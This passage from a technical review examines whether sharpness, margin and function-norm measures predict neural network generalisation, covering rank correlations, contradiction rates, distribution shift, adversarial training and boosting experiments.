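| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.34 | −0.37 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 from scratch | −0.05 | 0.29 | −0.53 | 0.05 |
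| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 from scratch | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.16 |

Sixteen of the 24 values are negative, and no column is entirely positive. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that none of the settings supports either hypothesis. The BERT row is the weakest evidence because all 50 copies have nearly the same accuracy on MNLI, which leaves little to predict. The ImageNet transformers are a fairer test because their test errors span 15 points.

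Normalising the logits had a large but inconsistent effect. For the transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, it moved tau for noise-based sharpness from −0.44 to 0.44, so the scale of the logits must account for much of the raw ranking. For the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, it moved tau for worst-case sharpness from −0.10 to −0.48. In the from-scratch group, normalised worst-case sharpness mainly separated the models with dropout or stochastic depth from those without, which did not match the split between good and bad models.

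The size of the perturbation matters just as much. On the ResNet-18 networks, worst-case sharpness without normalisation had a tau of −0.36 at the smallest radius and 0.26 at the largest. With normalisation, the same change in radius lowered tau from 0.30 to −0.04. Someone without test data could not tell which of these settings to trust.

Differences in pretraining data also made sharpness a misleading predictor. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k had clearly lower test error but higher worst-case sharpness than those trained only on ImageNet-1k.

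### Subgroups and the learning rate

Sharpness may have predicted test error poorly in the earlier experiments because the models were transformers, the datasets were large, or most of the networks had not fitted their training data closely. The CIFAR-10 experiment checked all three explanations. Among the ResNet-18 networks, sharpness correlated strongly with test error within subgroups that shared the same augmentation and the same use of mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, but the correlation broke down between subgroups. For vision transformers, the correlation was not strongly positive even within subgroups, and some networks with a tenfold difference in sharpness had the same test error.

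A measure can succeed within every subgroup and fail overall. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 8%, 9% and 10%, and three trained with augmentation have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and test errors of 4%, 5% and 6%. Tau is 1 within each subgroup. But in all nine pairs that mix the subgroups, the sharper network has the lower error, so the overall tau is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

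Sharpness did track the learning rate. Within each subgroup, the networks with larger learning rates were flatter, and the fine-tuned CLIP models showed a similar trend. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023) reviews a known reason for this link in the case of plain sharpness. A gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ along a direction with curvature λ. If ηλ is more than 2, each step lands farther from the minimum, so training cannot settle there. When each step uses the whole training set, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to rise to about 2/η and hover there, which is about 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and about 200 for 0.01. The link between magnitude-aware sharpness and the learning rate is an empirical finding.

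A large learning rate often helps a residual network that starts from random weights. It can hurt a pretrained model by overwriting features learned from far more data, especially when the test data is shifted. Since a high learning rate tends to produce low sharpness, whether low sharpness is a good sign depends on whether a high learning rate helps. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that batch size, momentum and weight decay also change the amount of noise in training, and that studies of sharpness commonly vary these settings. If so, positive correlations in several studies may reflect the same trend and not be independent evidence.

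They also doubt that any single definition of sharpness could work for all data. They trained 200 simple linear networks on a regression task with 200 inputs, 90% of which were irrelevant. Solutions that use few inputs do best on this task, and a suitably scaled average sharpness roughly measures how few inputs a solution uses. Its tau with test loss was about 0.8. Worst-case sharpness could rank the networks in nearly the opposite order because it depends on the largest coefficient. It would suit a task in which every input matters a little, but nobody knows whether photographs fit that case or the one with few relevant inputs.

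### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on both sharpness and the size of the weights. Jiang and colleagues combined the two with fixed formulas in their 2019 sweep, with disappointing results. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the formulas were at fault, so they didn't use one. Their method predicts that one of two models has the smaller generalization gap only if it has both lower sharpness and lower complexity.

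| Model | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| F | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| G | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| H | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

There is no prediction for F and G, because F is flatter but more complex. The other five of the six pairs are *candidate pairs*. Four of them come out as predicted, but F has a larger gap than H despite being lower on both measures. The *contradiction rate* is the share of candidate pairs that contradict the prediction, here 1/5, or 20%. It would be about 50% if the measures were unrelated to the gap. For a single measure, every pair is a candidate, and the rate is (1 − tau)/2 if there are no ties.

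Cheng and colleagues tried all 16 pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures. The sharpness measures are the magnitude-aware trace and top eigenvalue and the finite-scale version of each. The complexity measures are the weight norm (the length of the weight vector), the path norm, the product of spectral norms, and the *function norm*, a new measure of the size of the network's logits. For each architecture, they trained at least 48 networks, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01.

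The next table gives contradiction rates with sharpness measured as the finite-scale trace at the largest scale, σ = 0.5. The vision transformers used the AdamW optimiser and the others used stochastic gradient descent.

| Networks | Number | Function norm alone | Sharpness and weight norm | Sharpness and function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 25.7% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 34 | 24.1% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
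| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 58 | 16.2% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 13.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 24 | 10.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 12.0% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 28 | 17.2% | 39.5% | 12.8% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 29.1% | 40.0% | 31.3% |

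In the first six rows, weight norm does about as well as function norm. The scale of the perturbation matters a lot. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, the ordinary trace with weight norm has a contradiction rate of 49.5%, which is no better than chance, while the finite-scale trace has a rate of 3.4%. With AdamW and the function norm, using the finite-scale trace instead of the ordinary trace cuts the rate for ResNet-18 from 44.1% to 3.6%.

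### Pooling different architectures

Weight norm and function norm come apart when the pool contains networks of different kinds.

| Pool | Number | Function norm alone | Sharpness and weight norm | Sharpness and function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four architectures, CIFAR-10 | 152 | 12.0% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| The same four, with two optimisers | 309 | 11.8% | 27.0% | 6.6% |
| Three architectures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 88 | 16.2% | 9.2% | 3.0% |
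| Six architectures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 223 | 10.2% | 30.7% | 2.7% |

The four architectures are ResNet-18 and VGG13, each with and without batch normalisation. Sharpness with weight norm has a rate of at most 6.0% within each architecture, but 29.9% when the four are pooled. With function norm, the pooled rate is 2.1%.

The 2.1% contradiction rate is less impressive than it looks, because the method makes no prediction when its two measures disagree. On the four-architecture pool, function norm alone misorders 12.0% of all pairs, and the finite-scale trace alone misorders 36.1%. If there are no ties, these rates and the 2.1% imply that the two measures agree on only about 54% of pairs. On the rest, function norm is right about three times in four. Someone who needs a prediction for every pair could use function norm alone, with its 12.0% error rate.

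Agreement between the two measures is still informative. If their mistakes were independent, the contradiction rate would be about 7%, more than three times the actual rate. The same calculation for sharpness and weight norm gives about 27%, close to the 29.9% that Cheng and colleagues found, so weight norm adds little to sharpness on this pool.

Sharpness combined with function norm clearly fails for WideResNet without batch normalisation. All 47 networks had fitted their training data, but the combination contradicted the generalisation gap in 31.3% of candidate pairs, which is worse than function norm alone. Even the best of the 16 pairings of measures contradicted it in 27.7%. With batch normalisation the rate was 1.7%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether the networks without batch normalisation need better measures or some third factor.

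The six-architecture pool includes these 47 networks and still has a rate of 2.7%. Only 1,081 of its 24,753 pairs, about 4%, consist of two of the 47. Most pairs contain networks of different kinds, often on different datasets, and their gaps can differ widely. A measure can therefore score well on a broad pool and still be nearly useless for a group of models within it.

### Why the function norm pools better, and its relation to margin

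Cheng and colleagues compute the function norm by running a network on a fixed set of reference examples. For each example, they subtract the average logit from every logit, because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities. They square the results, sum them over all classes and examples, and take the square root. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2, and contribute 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 to the sum.

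Two networks with the same logits on the reference examples have the same function norm, however they are built, but their weight norms can differ. For example, if a ReLU network has one hidden unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, replacing that unit with two copies, each with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, leaves every prediction the same but raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to 2.5. Changes in width, depth and normalisation all shift the weight norm in similar ways. These shifts are often similar among networks of one architecture, which is probably why the weight norm works as a predictor within an architecture but fails on the pool.

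Cheng and colleagues also motivate the function norm theoretically, as a rough stand-in for a divergence between distributions of outputs. The KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound measures how far training has moved a distribution over weights from the prior. The KL divergence between the distributions of outputs that the weights produce is never larger, because many settings of the weights can give the same outputs. If both output distributions are normal with the same spread and the prior's is centred on zero, this divergence is proportional to the squared function norm.

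The function norm is closely related to the logit margin. With two classes and a margin of m, the centred logits are m/2 and −m/2, and their squares add up to m²/2, so the function norm is the square root of half the sum of squared margins. With more classes, each example contributes at least m²/2 to the squared norm.

So a network with large raw margins has a large function norm. But Cheng and colleagues find that a larger function norm goes with a larger gap, whereas margin theory associates larger margins with smaller gaps. Part of the explanation is that the margins are not normalised. Using the gap in loss as the target probably matters too. Every network has a training loss of at most 0.01, so the gap in loss is almost the same as the test loss, and a misclassified test image has a higher loss if the logits are larger. The function norm may therefore predict how confident a network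 is in its errors rather than how often it makes them. These results are good evidence about loss but much weaker evidence about held-out accuracy.

### Different training objectives

The training objective sets the scale of the logits, so raw margins and raw sharpness probably do not predict held-out accuracy reliably across networks trained with different objectives, even if they share an architecture. Most studies that test this look at sharpness, and most change the objective by adding a term such as weight decay to cross-entropy.

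MacDonald and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 90 epochs with different amounts of weight decay. Without weight decay, training loss and sharpness both fell to nearly zero, but the gap between training and test loss was relatively large. With weight decay, the networks were sharper and generalised better. This follows because large logits go with a flat loss, and weight decay keeps the weights, and therefore the logits, from growing without limit.

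They then varied the strength of label smoothing, mixup, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation, using ResNet-18 and VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Only sharpness-aware minimisation reduced sharpness, but all four reduced the *Jacobian norm* (the largest factor by which a network can amplify a tiny change to its input), at least at first. The Jacobian norm also tracked the generalisation gap much better than sharpness did.

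The Jacobian norm resembles the divisor in the first-order distance margin, so a network whose output changes less with its input has a larger distance margin for the same lead. These experiments give some indirect support to distance margins as predictors across training objectives, though MacDonald and colleagues did not compute margins. However, at the highest learning rate, ResNet-18 networks trained with larger batches had a smaller Jacobian norm but a larger generalization gap. VGG11 did not show this pattern.

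In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) ran a more closely matched comparison, in which all the networks for a given random seed started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. For each of ten seeds, they trained a baseline network and versions with weight decay or data augmentation, each with and without sharpness-aware minimisation. They repeated this for residual networks, VGG networks and vision transformers on three image datasets, using sharpness measures designed to be unaffected by the rescaling of layers. The regularised networks were usually sharper than the baselines and usually generalised better.

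In their 240 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the relationship between sharpness and the generalisation gap again differed between subgroups. Flatter networks had clearly smaller gaps among those trained without regularisation, but there was no such trend among those trained with augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation.

Differences in training loss probably explain part of this. One of the measures, the Fisher–Rao norm, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss for that weight, averages the total over batches, takes the square root and multiplies by the number of layers. If a network fits its training images almost perfectly, the gradients are close to zero and so is the measure. A baseline network that has memorised its training images will therefore look flatter than one trained on augmented images, which fits the originals less tightly.

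Mason-Williams and colleagues also ran an experiment in which margin changed sharpness but not accuracy. They drew 100 points on two circles, one inside the other, and trained small networks to tell which circle a point belonged to. Then they moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly at every spacing, but sharpness rose as the gap shrank. When the classes are close, the boundary has to pass through a narrow space, so a small change to the weights raises the loss more. This is a reason not to compare sharpness between datasets, because one task may need a tighter boundary than another.

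A theoretical result in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) relates label smoothing with two classes to squared loss whose targets are the logits that label smoothing aims for. If the wrong class gets a probability of 0.1, the targets are ln 9 and −ln 9, about 2.2 and −2.2. When a network can fit these targets exactly, the same weights minimise both losses, and their sharpness under the two losses differs only by a constant factor. Ranking these solutions by sharpness therefore gives the same order under either loss. Plain cross-entropy has no such counterpart because its minimum lies at infinity.

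*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) compares networks trained with the two losses. With label smoothing, test error fell faster during training, the representations of each class clustered more tightly, and the classes were more evenly separated. Label smoothing holds the logits down, so raw logit margins would tend to be larger with plain cross-entropy. A margin measured relative to the spread of the representation might instead be larger with label smoothing, consistent with its faster drop in test error. This is a guess based on two kinds of training and would need testing on a large collection of networks.

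None of these studies or the earlier sweeps uses margin to rank a single collection of networks, some trained with cross-entropy, some with label smoothing and some with squared loss. Sharpness rankings mostly did not hold when weight decay, augmentation or mixup was added.

### Language models

There is little evidence for language models, and most of it comes from changing how models train rather than from ranking finished ones. Of the collections of language models discussed here, only the 50 copies of BERT have published correlations with sharpness, and those were close to zero or negative.

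In *EFlat-LoRA*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for flat minima in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune large models with little memory. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains only a correction BA, the product of two much smaller matrices. If sharpness-aware minimisation is applied to B and A separately, the two perturbations interact, and the worst case for the pair may not be the worst case for the full matrix. Deng and colleagues instead estimated the worst perturbation of the full matrix and converted it into an equivalent change to B alone. Their faster version reuses a running average of earlier perturbations, so it needs only one gradient per step. On GPT-2 it took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as plain LoRA.

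On RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, LoRA with perturbations averaged 89.4 over eight language tasks, against 88.4 for plain LoRA and 88.9 for training all the weights. On Qwen-VL-Chat, which answers questions about images, a perturbation radius of 0.2 raised accuracy on the ScienceQA benchmark from plain LoRA's 90.1% to 91.6%. The other three radii tested gave 90.0%, 90.0% and 89.6%, slightly below plain LoRA. On VizWiz, a benchmark of questions from blind people, the best radius was 0.05.

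Deng and colleagues conclude that the generalisation of LoRA is closely related to sharpness, but their main comparisons don't establish this. The comparisons list the accuracy of each training method but not the sharpness of the resulting models, so they can't show whether flatter models were more accurate. The extra accuracy might come from some other effect of the method. The gain also depends on choosing the right radius for each task, which requires held-out data.

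*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures sharpness in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Perturbing only the output layer during this training improved the results for Mistral-7B and lowered the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, from 13,370 to 11,860, or about 11%. This compares two training methods on one model, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation.

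*Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) reports that ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation does not help language modelling, because training can reduce sharpness by manipulating the logits without making the function any simpler. A modified method that prevents this did improve generalisation. If training can lower sharpness this way, low sharpness in a trained language model is weak evidence of good generalisation, at least until the effect of the logits is removed.

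### Conditions for comparing models

Together, these studies support using margin or sharpness to compare models only under four conditions, and meeting them does not guarantee a good ranking.

1. The models have the same training loss. Otherwise sharpness partly measures how closely each model fits its training data. Cheng and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.01, which still allows one network to have a loss of 0.01 and another 0.0001, so comparing models at a matched loss would be safer. Large models that never get near zero loss need a matched loss as well. The vision transformers on CIFAR-10 all had at most 1% training error, and sharpness still ranked them badly.

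2. The logits are on one scale. The simplest way to achieve this is to compare only models with the same objective and the same regularisation. Dividing by the standard deviation of the logits is an alternative, but it helped in some of the 2023 settings and hurt in others, so it needs checking on similar models first.

3. Rescaling the weights does not affect the measure. Without this, a pool of architectures mixes differences in predictions with differences in how the networks store them. Magnitude-aware sharpness meets the condition for the common rescalings and fails for some that transformers allow. Function norm and distances measured at the input meet it fully, since they depend only on the function that the network computes.

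4. The researcher states the population of models in advance, along with the measure, the perturbation radius and the target. Changing the radius reversed the sign of the correlation for ResNet-18, and pooling six architectures hid a group on which the measure failed. A result for one population says little about another, so the models used to validate a measure should include the kinds of difference that the user will face, with a separate score for each kind.

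## Prediction when the test data differ from the training data

In nearly all the experiments so far, the test images came from the same source as the training images. A classifier in use often receives other data, such as noisier photographs, drawings of objects it learned from photographs, or images altered to fool it. If flat minima help because they tolerate small differences between training and test data, low sharpness should matter even more when the two come from different sources. The evidence only partly supports this. The sign of the relationship depends on the kind of shift, the architecture and the exact quantity researchers try to predict.

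### A benchmark with noisy images

In *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained almost 13,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed about 40 measures for each. ("IID" refers to the assumption that training and test examples come from the same source.) A later version, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, drops some of the experiments and adds a test of how well each measure works for choosing between models.

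Each network uses one of three convolutional designs: a small three-layer network, a 32-layer residual network or Network in Network. For each design, the researchers varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. They also varied the width and depth of Network in Network. They trained every network for 100 epochs on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept the other 20% for validation.

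The networks were then tested on two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted copies of the images, and CIFAR-10-P turns each image into a short sequence of slightly different frames. Both include many kinds of change, but the main results use only Gaussian noise, so those results may not apply to blur, fog or a new camera.

The main target is the noisy gap, which is the network's accuracy on clean training images minus its accuracy on noisy test images. For example, a network that scores 100% on its training images, 90% on clean test images and 60% on noisy ones has a noisy gap of 40 points, made up of an ordinary gap of 10 points and a 30-point drop caused by the noise.

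### Rank correlations on clean and noisy images

The first test uses the granulated Kendall score, which compares networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. The table gives the average score over the three designs for some of the measures. A positive score means that a higher value of the measure tends to go with a larger gap.

| Measure | Clean gap | Gap on CIFAR-10-C | Gap on CIFAR-10-P |
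|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse logit margin (10th percentile) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Sharpness after one gradient step | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness (random noise) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Weight norm divided by margin | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The input-gradient norm measures how fast the loss changes as the pixels of a training image change. Like the inverse margin, it was almost useless on clean images and somewhat informative on noisy ones. But even the best score in the table, 0.29, corresponds to ordering only about 65% of pairs correctly.

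The averages also don't show how much the results differed between designs. For Network in Network, the inverse margin scored 0.44 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.45 on CIFAR-10-P, higher than any other measure. For the residual networks, it scored 0.06 and 0.08, little better than chance.

Across all the residual networks, one-step sharpness correlated positively with the noisy gap (Kendall's tau = 0.30). Of the two parts of that gap, sharpness correlated positively with the ordinary gap (0.45) but negatively with the drop from clean to noisy test accuracy (−0.33). Sharper residual networks therefore tended to lose less accuracy to the noise, and sharpness predicted their noisy gap only because it predicted the gap already present on clean images.

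### Errors by hyperparameter

The second test uses the sign-error, which is how often a measure wrongly predicts whether the gap grows or shrinks from one setting to another. As in the 2020 sweep, the researchers looked at the worst cases as well as the average. When only the learning rate changed, most measures made many errors on both clean and noisy images, though a few sharpness and gradient measures did better.

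When only weight decay changed, the inverse margin had a score of −0.22 with the clean gap and 0.22 with the noisy gap, meaning it ordered about 61% of pairs wrongly on clean images and 39% on noisy ones. The clean score was almost the same in the 2019 sweep, at −0.21.

Weight decay may explain why the sign changed. The length of the weight vector, which weight decay reduces, had a score of 0.29 with the clean gap and −0.18 with the noisy gap, so more weight decay seems to have narrowed the clean gap and widened the noisy one. Weight decay also tends to shrink the logits, and with them the margins. Any measure that tracks the amount of weight decay would change sign in this way, whether or not margins are related to noise resistance.

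### Regret when a measure chooses the model

Correlations do not tell a user how much they would lose by relying on a measure. Nakai and colleagues therefore ran a third test, in which they used each measure to choose one network from a set of candidates with the same design. For most measures they chose the network with the lowest value. The normalised regret of the choice is

(gap of the chosen network − smallest gap in the set) / (largest gap − smallest gap)

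For example, if the gaps in a set range from 20 to 60 points and the chosen network has a gap of 28, the regret is (28 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.2. A regret of 0 means the choice was the best possible, and 1 means it was the worst. The researchers removed every network with a training loss above 0.01, which left about three quarters of the networks, and then averaged the regret over 26 candidate sets, 13 for each of the two noisy test sets.

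| Method of choosing | Regret | 95% interval | Regret without the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness times distance from initial weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 0.071 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 0.144 |
| Sharpness after one gradient step | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 0.243 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness (random noise) | 0.165 | 0.118–0.221 | 0.104 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 0.300 |
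| Training loss | 0.180 | 0.120–0.250 | 0.351 |
| Inverse logit margin | 0.195 | 0.131–0.264 | 0.303 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 0.478 |
| Weight norm divided by margin | 0.550 | 0.442–0.657 | 0.354 |

The paper classifies the measure in the top row as magnitude-aware sharpness, but the measure differs from the usual definition. The researchers add noise to each group of weights in proportion to the spread of the values in that group, record the largest rise in loss, and multiply that rise by the typical distance the weights have moved since the start of training. The version that perturbs each weight in proportion to its own size has a regret of 0.165.

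With the loss limit in place, nearly all the methods in the table do much better than choosing at random, but the data don't show which is best. The intervals for the two leading measures overlap heavily with the interval for clean validation accuracy. The two leaders are also the best of about 40 measures on these same candidate sets, so part of their lead is probably luck. This concern applies less to validation accuracy, which is the obvious method to try first. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat the candidate sets as independent even though some share designs and trained networks.

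Choosing a network by its inverse margin gave about half the regret of choosing at random, but did no better than choosing the network with the lowest training loss. Choosing by the weight norm divided by the margin was worse than choosing at random. Networks whose weights had moved farther during training tended to have smaller noisy gaps, so choosing small norms was the wrong strategy here.

The researchers also averaged the regret over families of related measures, and the results again differed by network design. For Network in Network, the family based on how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy had a regret of 0.14, against 0.43 for a random choice. For the residual networks, the best family had a regret of 0.31, against 0.36 for a random choice.

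The researchers also tested whether the measure that worked best under one kind of shift would work under another. They used the labels from one noisy test set to rank the measures by regret, then applied the top-ranked measure to the other noisy test set. The regret was 0.20 in one direction and 0.27 in the other, compared with 0.16 and 0.21 when they ranked the measures on clean data. With only ten candidate sets, these differences could be due to chance, but using labelled noisy images brought no visible benefit.

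### What the loss limit and the target do to the ranking

The loss limit of 0.01 strongly affects these results. Nakai and colleagues applied it to finished networks during the analysis and give no source for the value. Without it, the top measure's regret falls to 0.071 and validation accuracy's rises to 0.300.

The choice of target probably explains much of this change. A network that has learned almost nothing has a gap close to zero. Its loss also hardly changes when its weights do, because its predictions were already nearly useless. Choosing the network with the lowest sharpness would therefore select this one and receive a very low regret score. Choosing by validation accuracy would correctly reject it but receive a high regret score.

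With the limit, every candidate fits its training data closely, so a smaller gap nearly always means higher accuracy on the noisy images. The column with the limit is therefore the better guide for choosing an accurate classifier. In that column, sharpness has at most a small advantage over a validation set of clean images.

The same problem arises with a more realistic shift in the 2025 study of detectors for spliced photographs, which tries to predict how much accuracy a detector loses on images from other sources. Even if the margin predicted this loss perfectly, a user could not identify the most accurate detector on the new images from the margin alone, because a detector that was more accurate before the shift can lose more accuracy and still be the best.

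### Sharper models with lower error on shifted data

Andriushchenko and colleagues used test error as the target, which avoids this problem. They took the 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet and tested them on three shifted versions of the dataset. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the objects, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. They measured worst-case magnitude-aware sharpness on the original training images, so the measure contained no information about the shifted data.

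Without normalised logits, the flattest models tended to have the highest error on both the shifted sets and ordinary test images. In several of their settings, the researchers found that error on shifted data was consistently lower for sharper models, and they concluded that sharper minima can generalise better. This is the opposite of the intuition that flatter minima generalise better.

Dividing the logits by their standard deviation did not make the intuition hold. With this normalization, sharpness mainly separated the models with dropout or stochastic depth from the rest, as it did on ordinary images. Within each group, models with more weight decay fairly consistently had lower error on the three shifted sets, but sharpness did not reflect this.

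Weight decay may also explain part of the negative relationship. It keeps the logits small, so a model trained with more weight decay can look sharper when sharpness is measured without normalisation. If weight decay also improved accuracy on drawings and renditions, sharper models would have lower error there even if sharpness itself had no effect. But in the CIFAR-10 networks, more weight decay seems to have widened the gap on noisy images. Whether sharpness predicts better or worse accuracy could therefore depend on which training settings help with a particular shift.

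The first version of the paper by Nakai and colleagues contains a second example. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on two collections of images, PACS and VLCS. PACS consists of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets. They trained each network on some of the sources and tested it on another. Sharper networks had smaller gaps on the unseen source, the opposite of the relationship found in the CIFAR-10 networks.

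Nakai and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already lies in a broad flat region, and that adapting to a new task may require moving to a sharper point within it, but they did not test this. Another possible cause is that high learning rates flatten networks but can harm pretrained ones. Neither explanation fits the 56 transformers, because they started from random weights. The later version of the paper covers only the CIFAR-10 networks, so the fine-tuning result is best treated as provisional.

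### Images altered by an attacker

An adversarial attack is a more extreme shift, because the attacker changes each image to make the network fail. In 2023, researchers computed about two dozen measures for a large collection of networks trained to resist such attacks. They compared the measures with *robust test accuracy* (accuracy on attacked test images) and with the *robust gap* (accuracy on attacked training images minus robust test accuracy).

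The inverse margin on ordinary training images had a tau of 0.44 with robust test accuracy but close to zero with the robust gap. The two targets can rank the same networks very differently, as in this invented example.

| Network | Attacked training images | Attacked test images | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Moderate fit | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Close fit | 95% | 45% | 50 points |

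The network with no resistance has the smallest gap and the lowest robust accuracy. A measure that separates resistant networks from the others can therefore predict robust accuracy even if it predicts the gap poorly. The collection included both kinds of network, so this is a likely explanation for the difference.

The positive tau of 0.44 also runs against margin theory. The measure is the inverse of the margin, so networks with smaller margins on ordinary images tended to be more robust. Training against attacks usually makes a network less confident, which would shrink its raw logit margins. The measure may therefore have reflected the training method rather than the distance to the decision boundary. It also predicted the size of differences in robust accuracy poorly, since a linear regression that included the inverse margin had an R-squared of only 0.05.

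When the researchers kept only networks with a reasonably low loss on attacked training images, the inverse margin correlated with the robust gap (tau = −0.48), so networks with larger margins on ordinary images tended to have larger robust gaps. In the same group, sharpness measured on attacked training images had almost no correlation with the robust gap (tau = 0.02). The researchers concluded that flatness measures are not reliable indicators for adversarially trained networks.

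The input-gradient norm, one of the two best measures for choosing networks under noise, had the wrong sign here. Its tau with the robust gap was −0.63 in the same group, so networks with smaller input gradients tended to have larger gaps. The average loss on ordinary training images had almost the same tau, −0.62. The gradient norm and the loss are both close to zero for a network that has nearly memorised its training images, and in adversarial training such networks often perform much worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images.

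## Experiments that change margin or sharpness directly

Low sharpness may correlate with high test accuracy only because a high learning rate produces both. To find out whether margin or sharpness matters in itself, researchers change one of them directly and measure test accuracy. The effect of either one is hard to isolate because every known way of raising the margin or reducing sharpness also changes something else about the classifier.

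### Boosting for the smallest margin

The oldest experiment of this kind concerns boosting, where theory bounds the test error of a weighted vote in terms of the margins of its training examples. Breiman's *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999) introduced arc-gv, a boosting algorithm that maximizes the smallest training margin.

Arc-gv differs from AdaBoost only in the weight it gives each new classifier. If e is the classifier's edge (its accuracy minus its error on the reweighted training examples), AdaBoost's weight is

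½ · ln((1 + e)/(1 − e))

Arc-gv gives each classifier AdaBoost's weight minus ½ · ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)), where m is the vote's smallest margin so far. For a classifier with an edge of 0.4 when m = 0.2, AdaBoost's weight is 0.42 and arc-gv's is 0.22. Arc-gv gives no weight to a classifier whose edge equals m.

Breiman ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 100 rounds with decision trees of 16 leaves. Arc-gv had consistently larger margins but higher test error on almost every dataset, so he concluded that the margin explanation of AdaBoost was incomplete.

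Schapire, who had co-written the original margin theory, repeated the experiment with Reyzin in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006). The margins did not clearly differ until 500 rounds. The table gives averages over ten random splits of each dataset, with AdaBoost first and arc-gv second in each column.

| Dataset | Test error | Smallest margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
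| Breast cancer | 2.46%, 3.04% | 0.61, 0.64 | 7.86, 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46%, 7.69% | 0.77, 0.97 | 7.23, 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96%, 1.76% | 0.88, 0.95 | 7.41, 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04%, 2.38% | 0.49, 0.53 | 6.70, 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18%, 3.45% | 0.42, 0.46 | 6.67, 7.12 |

Their explanation is that arc-gv chose deeper trees (last column), and the bound on test error also depends on how complex the individual classifiers are. A looser depth limit allows many more 16-leaf trees, so deeper trees are more likely to overfit. In line with this, the average difference between a single tree's test and training error was larger for arc-gv on all five datasets. The explanation is weakest for the digits 1 and 7, where the trees were almost equally deep but arc-gv's test error was nearly twice as high.

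Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which all have about the same complexity because each is a tree with a single test. After 100 rounds, arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five datasets, but it had raised the minimum by lowering the other margins. AdaBoost had the larger average margin on all five datasets (0.27 against 0.07 on breast cancer, for example) and the lower test error on four.

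This reply shows that the theory never predicted a win for arc-gv, but not that larger margins lower the test error when nothing else changes. Showing that would require simple classifiers of fixed complexity with which arc-gv raises the whole margin distribution, and Reyzin and Schapire found none. Choosing the classifier with the larger minimum margin would have meant choosing the worse one on every dataset in the table.

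### Setting the normalised margin of a network

Ordinary training doesn't control a network's normalised margin, so Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, built a procedure that does:

1. Rescale every training input to the same length.
2. Use a squared loss that pushes each example's margin towards a chosen target, such as 1 or 100.
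3. After every training step, rescale each layer's weights to a fixed norm.

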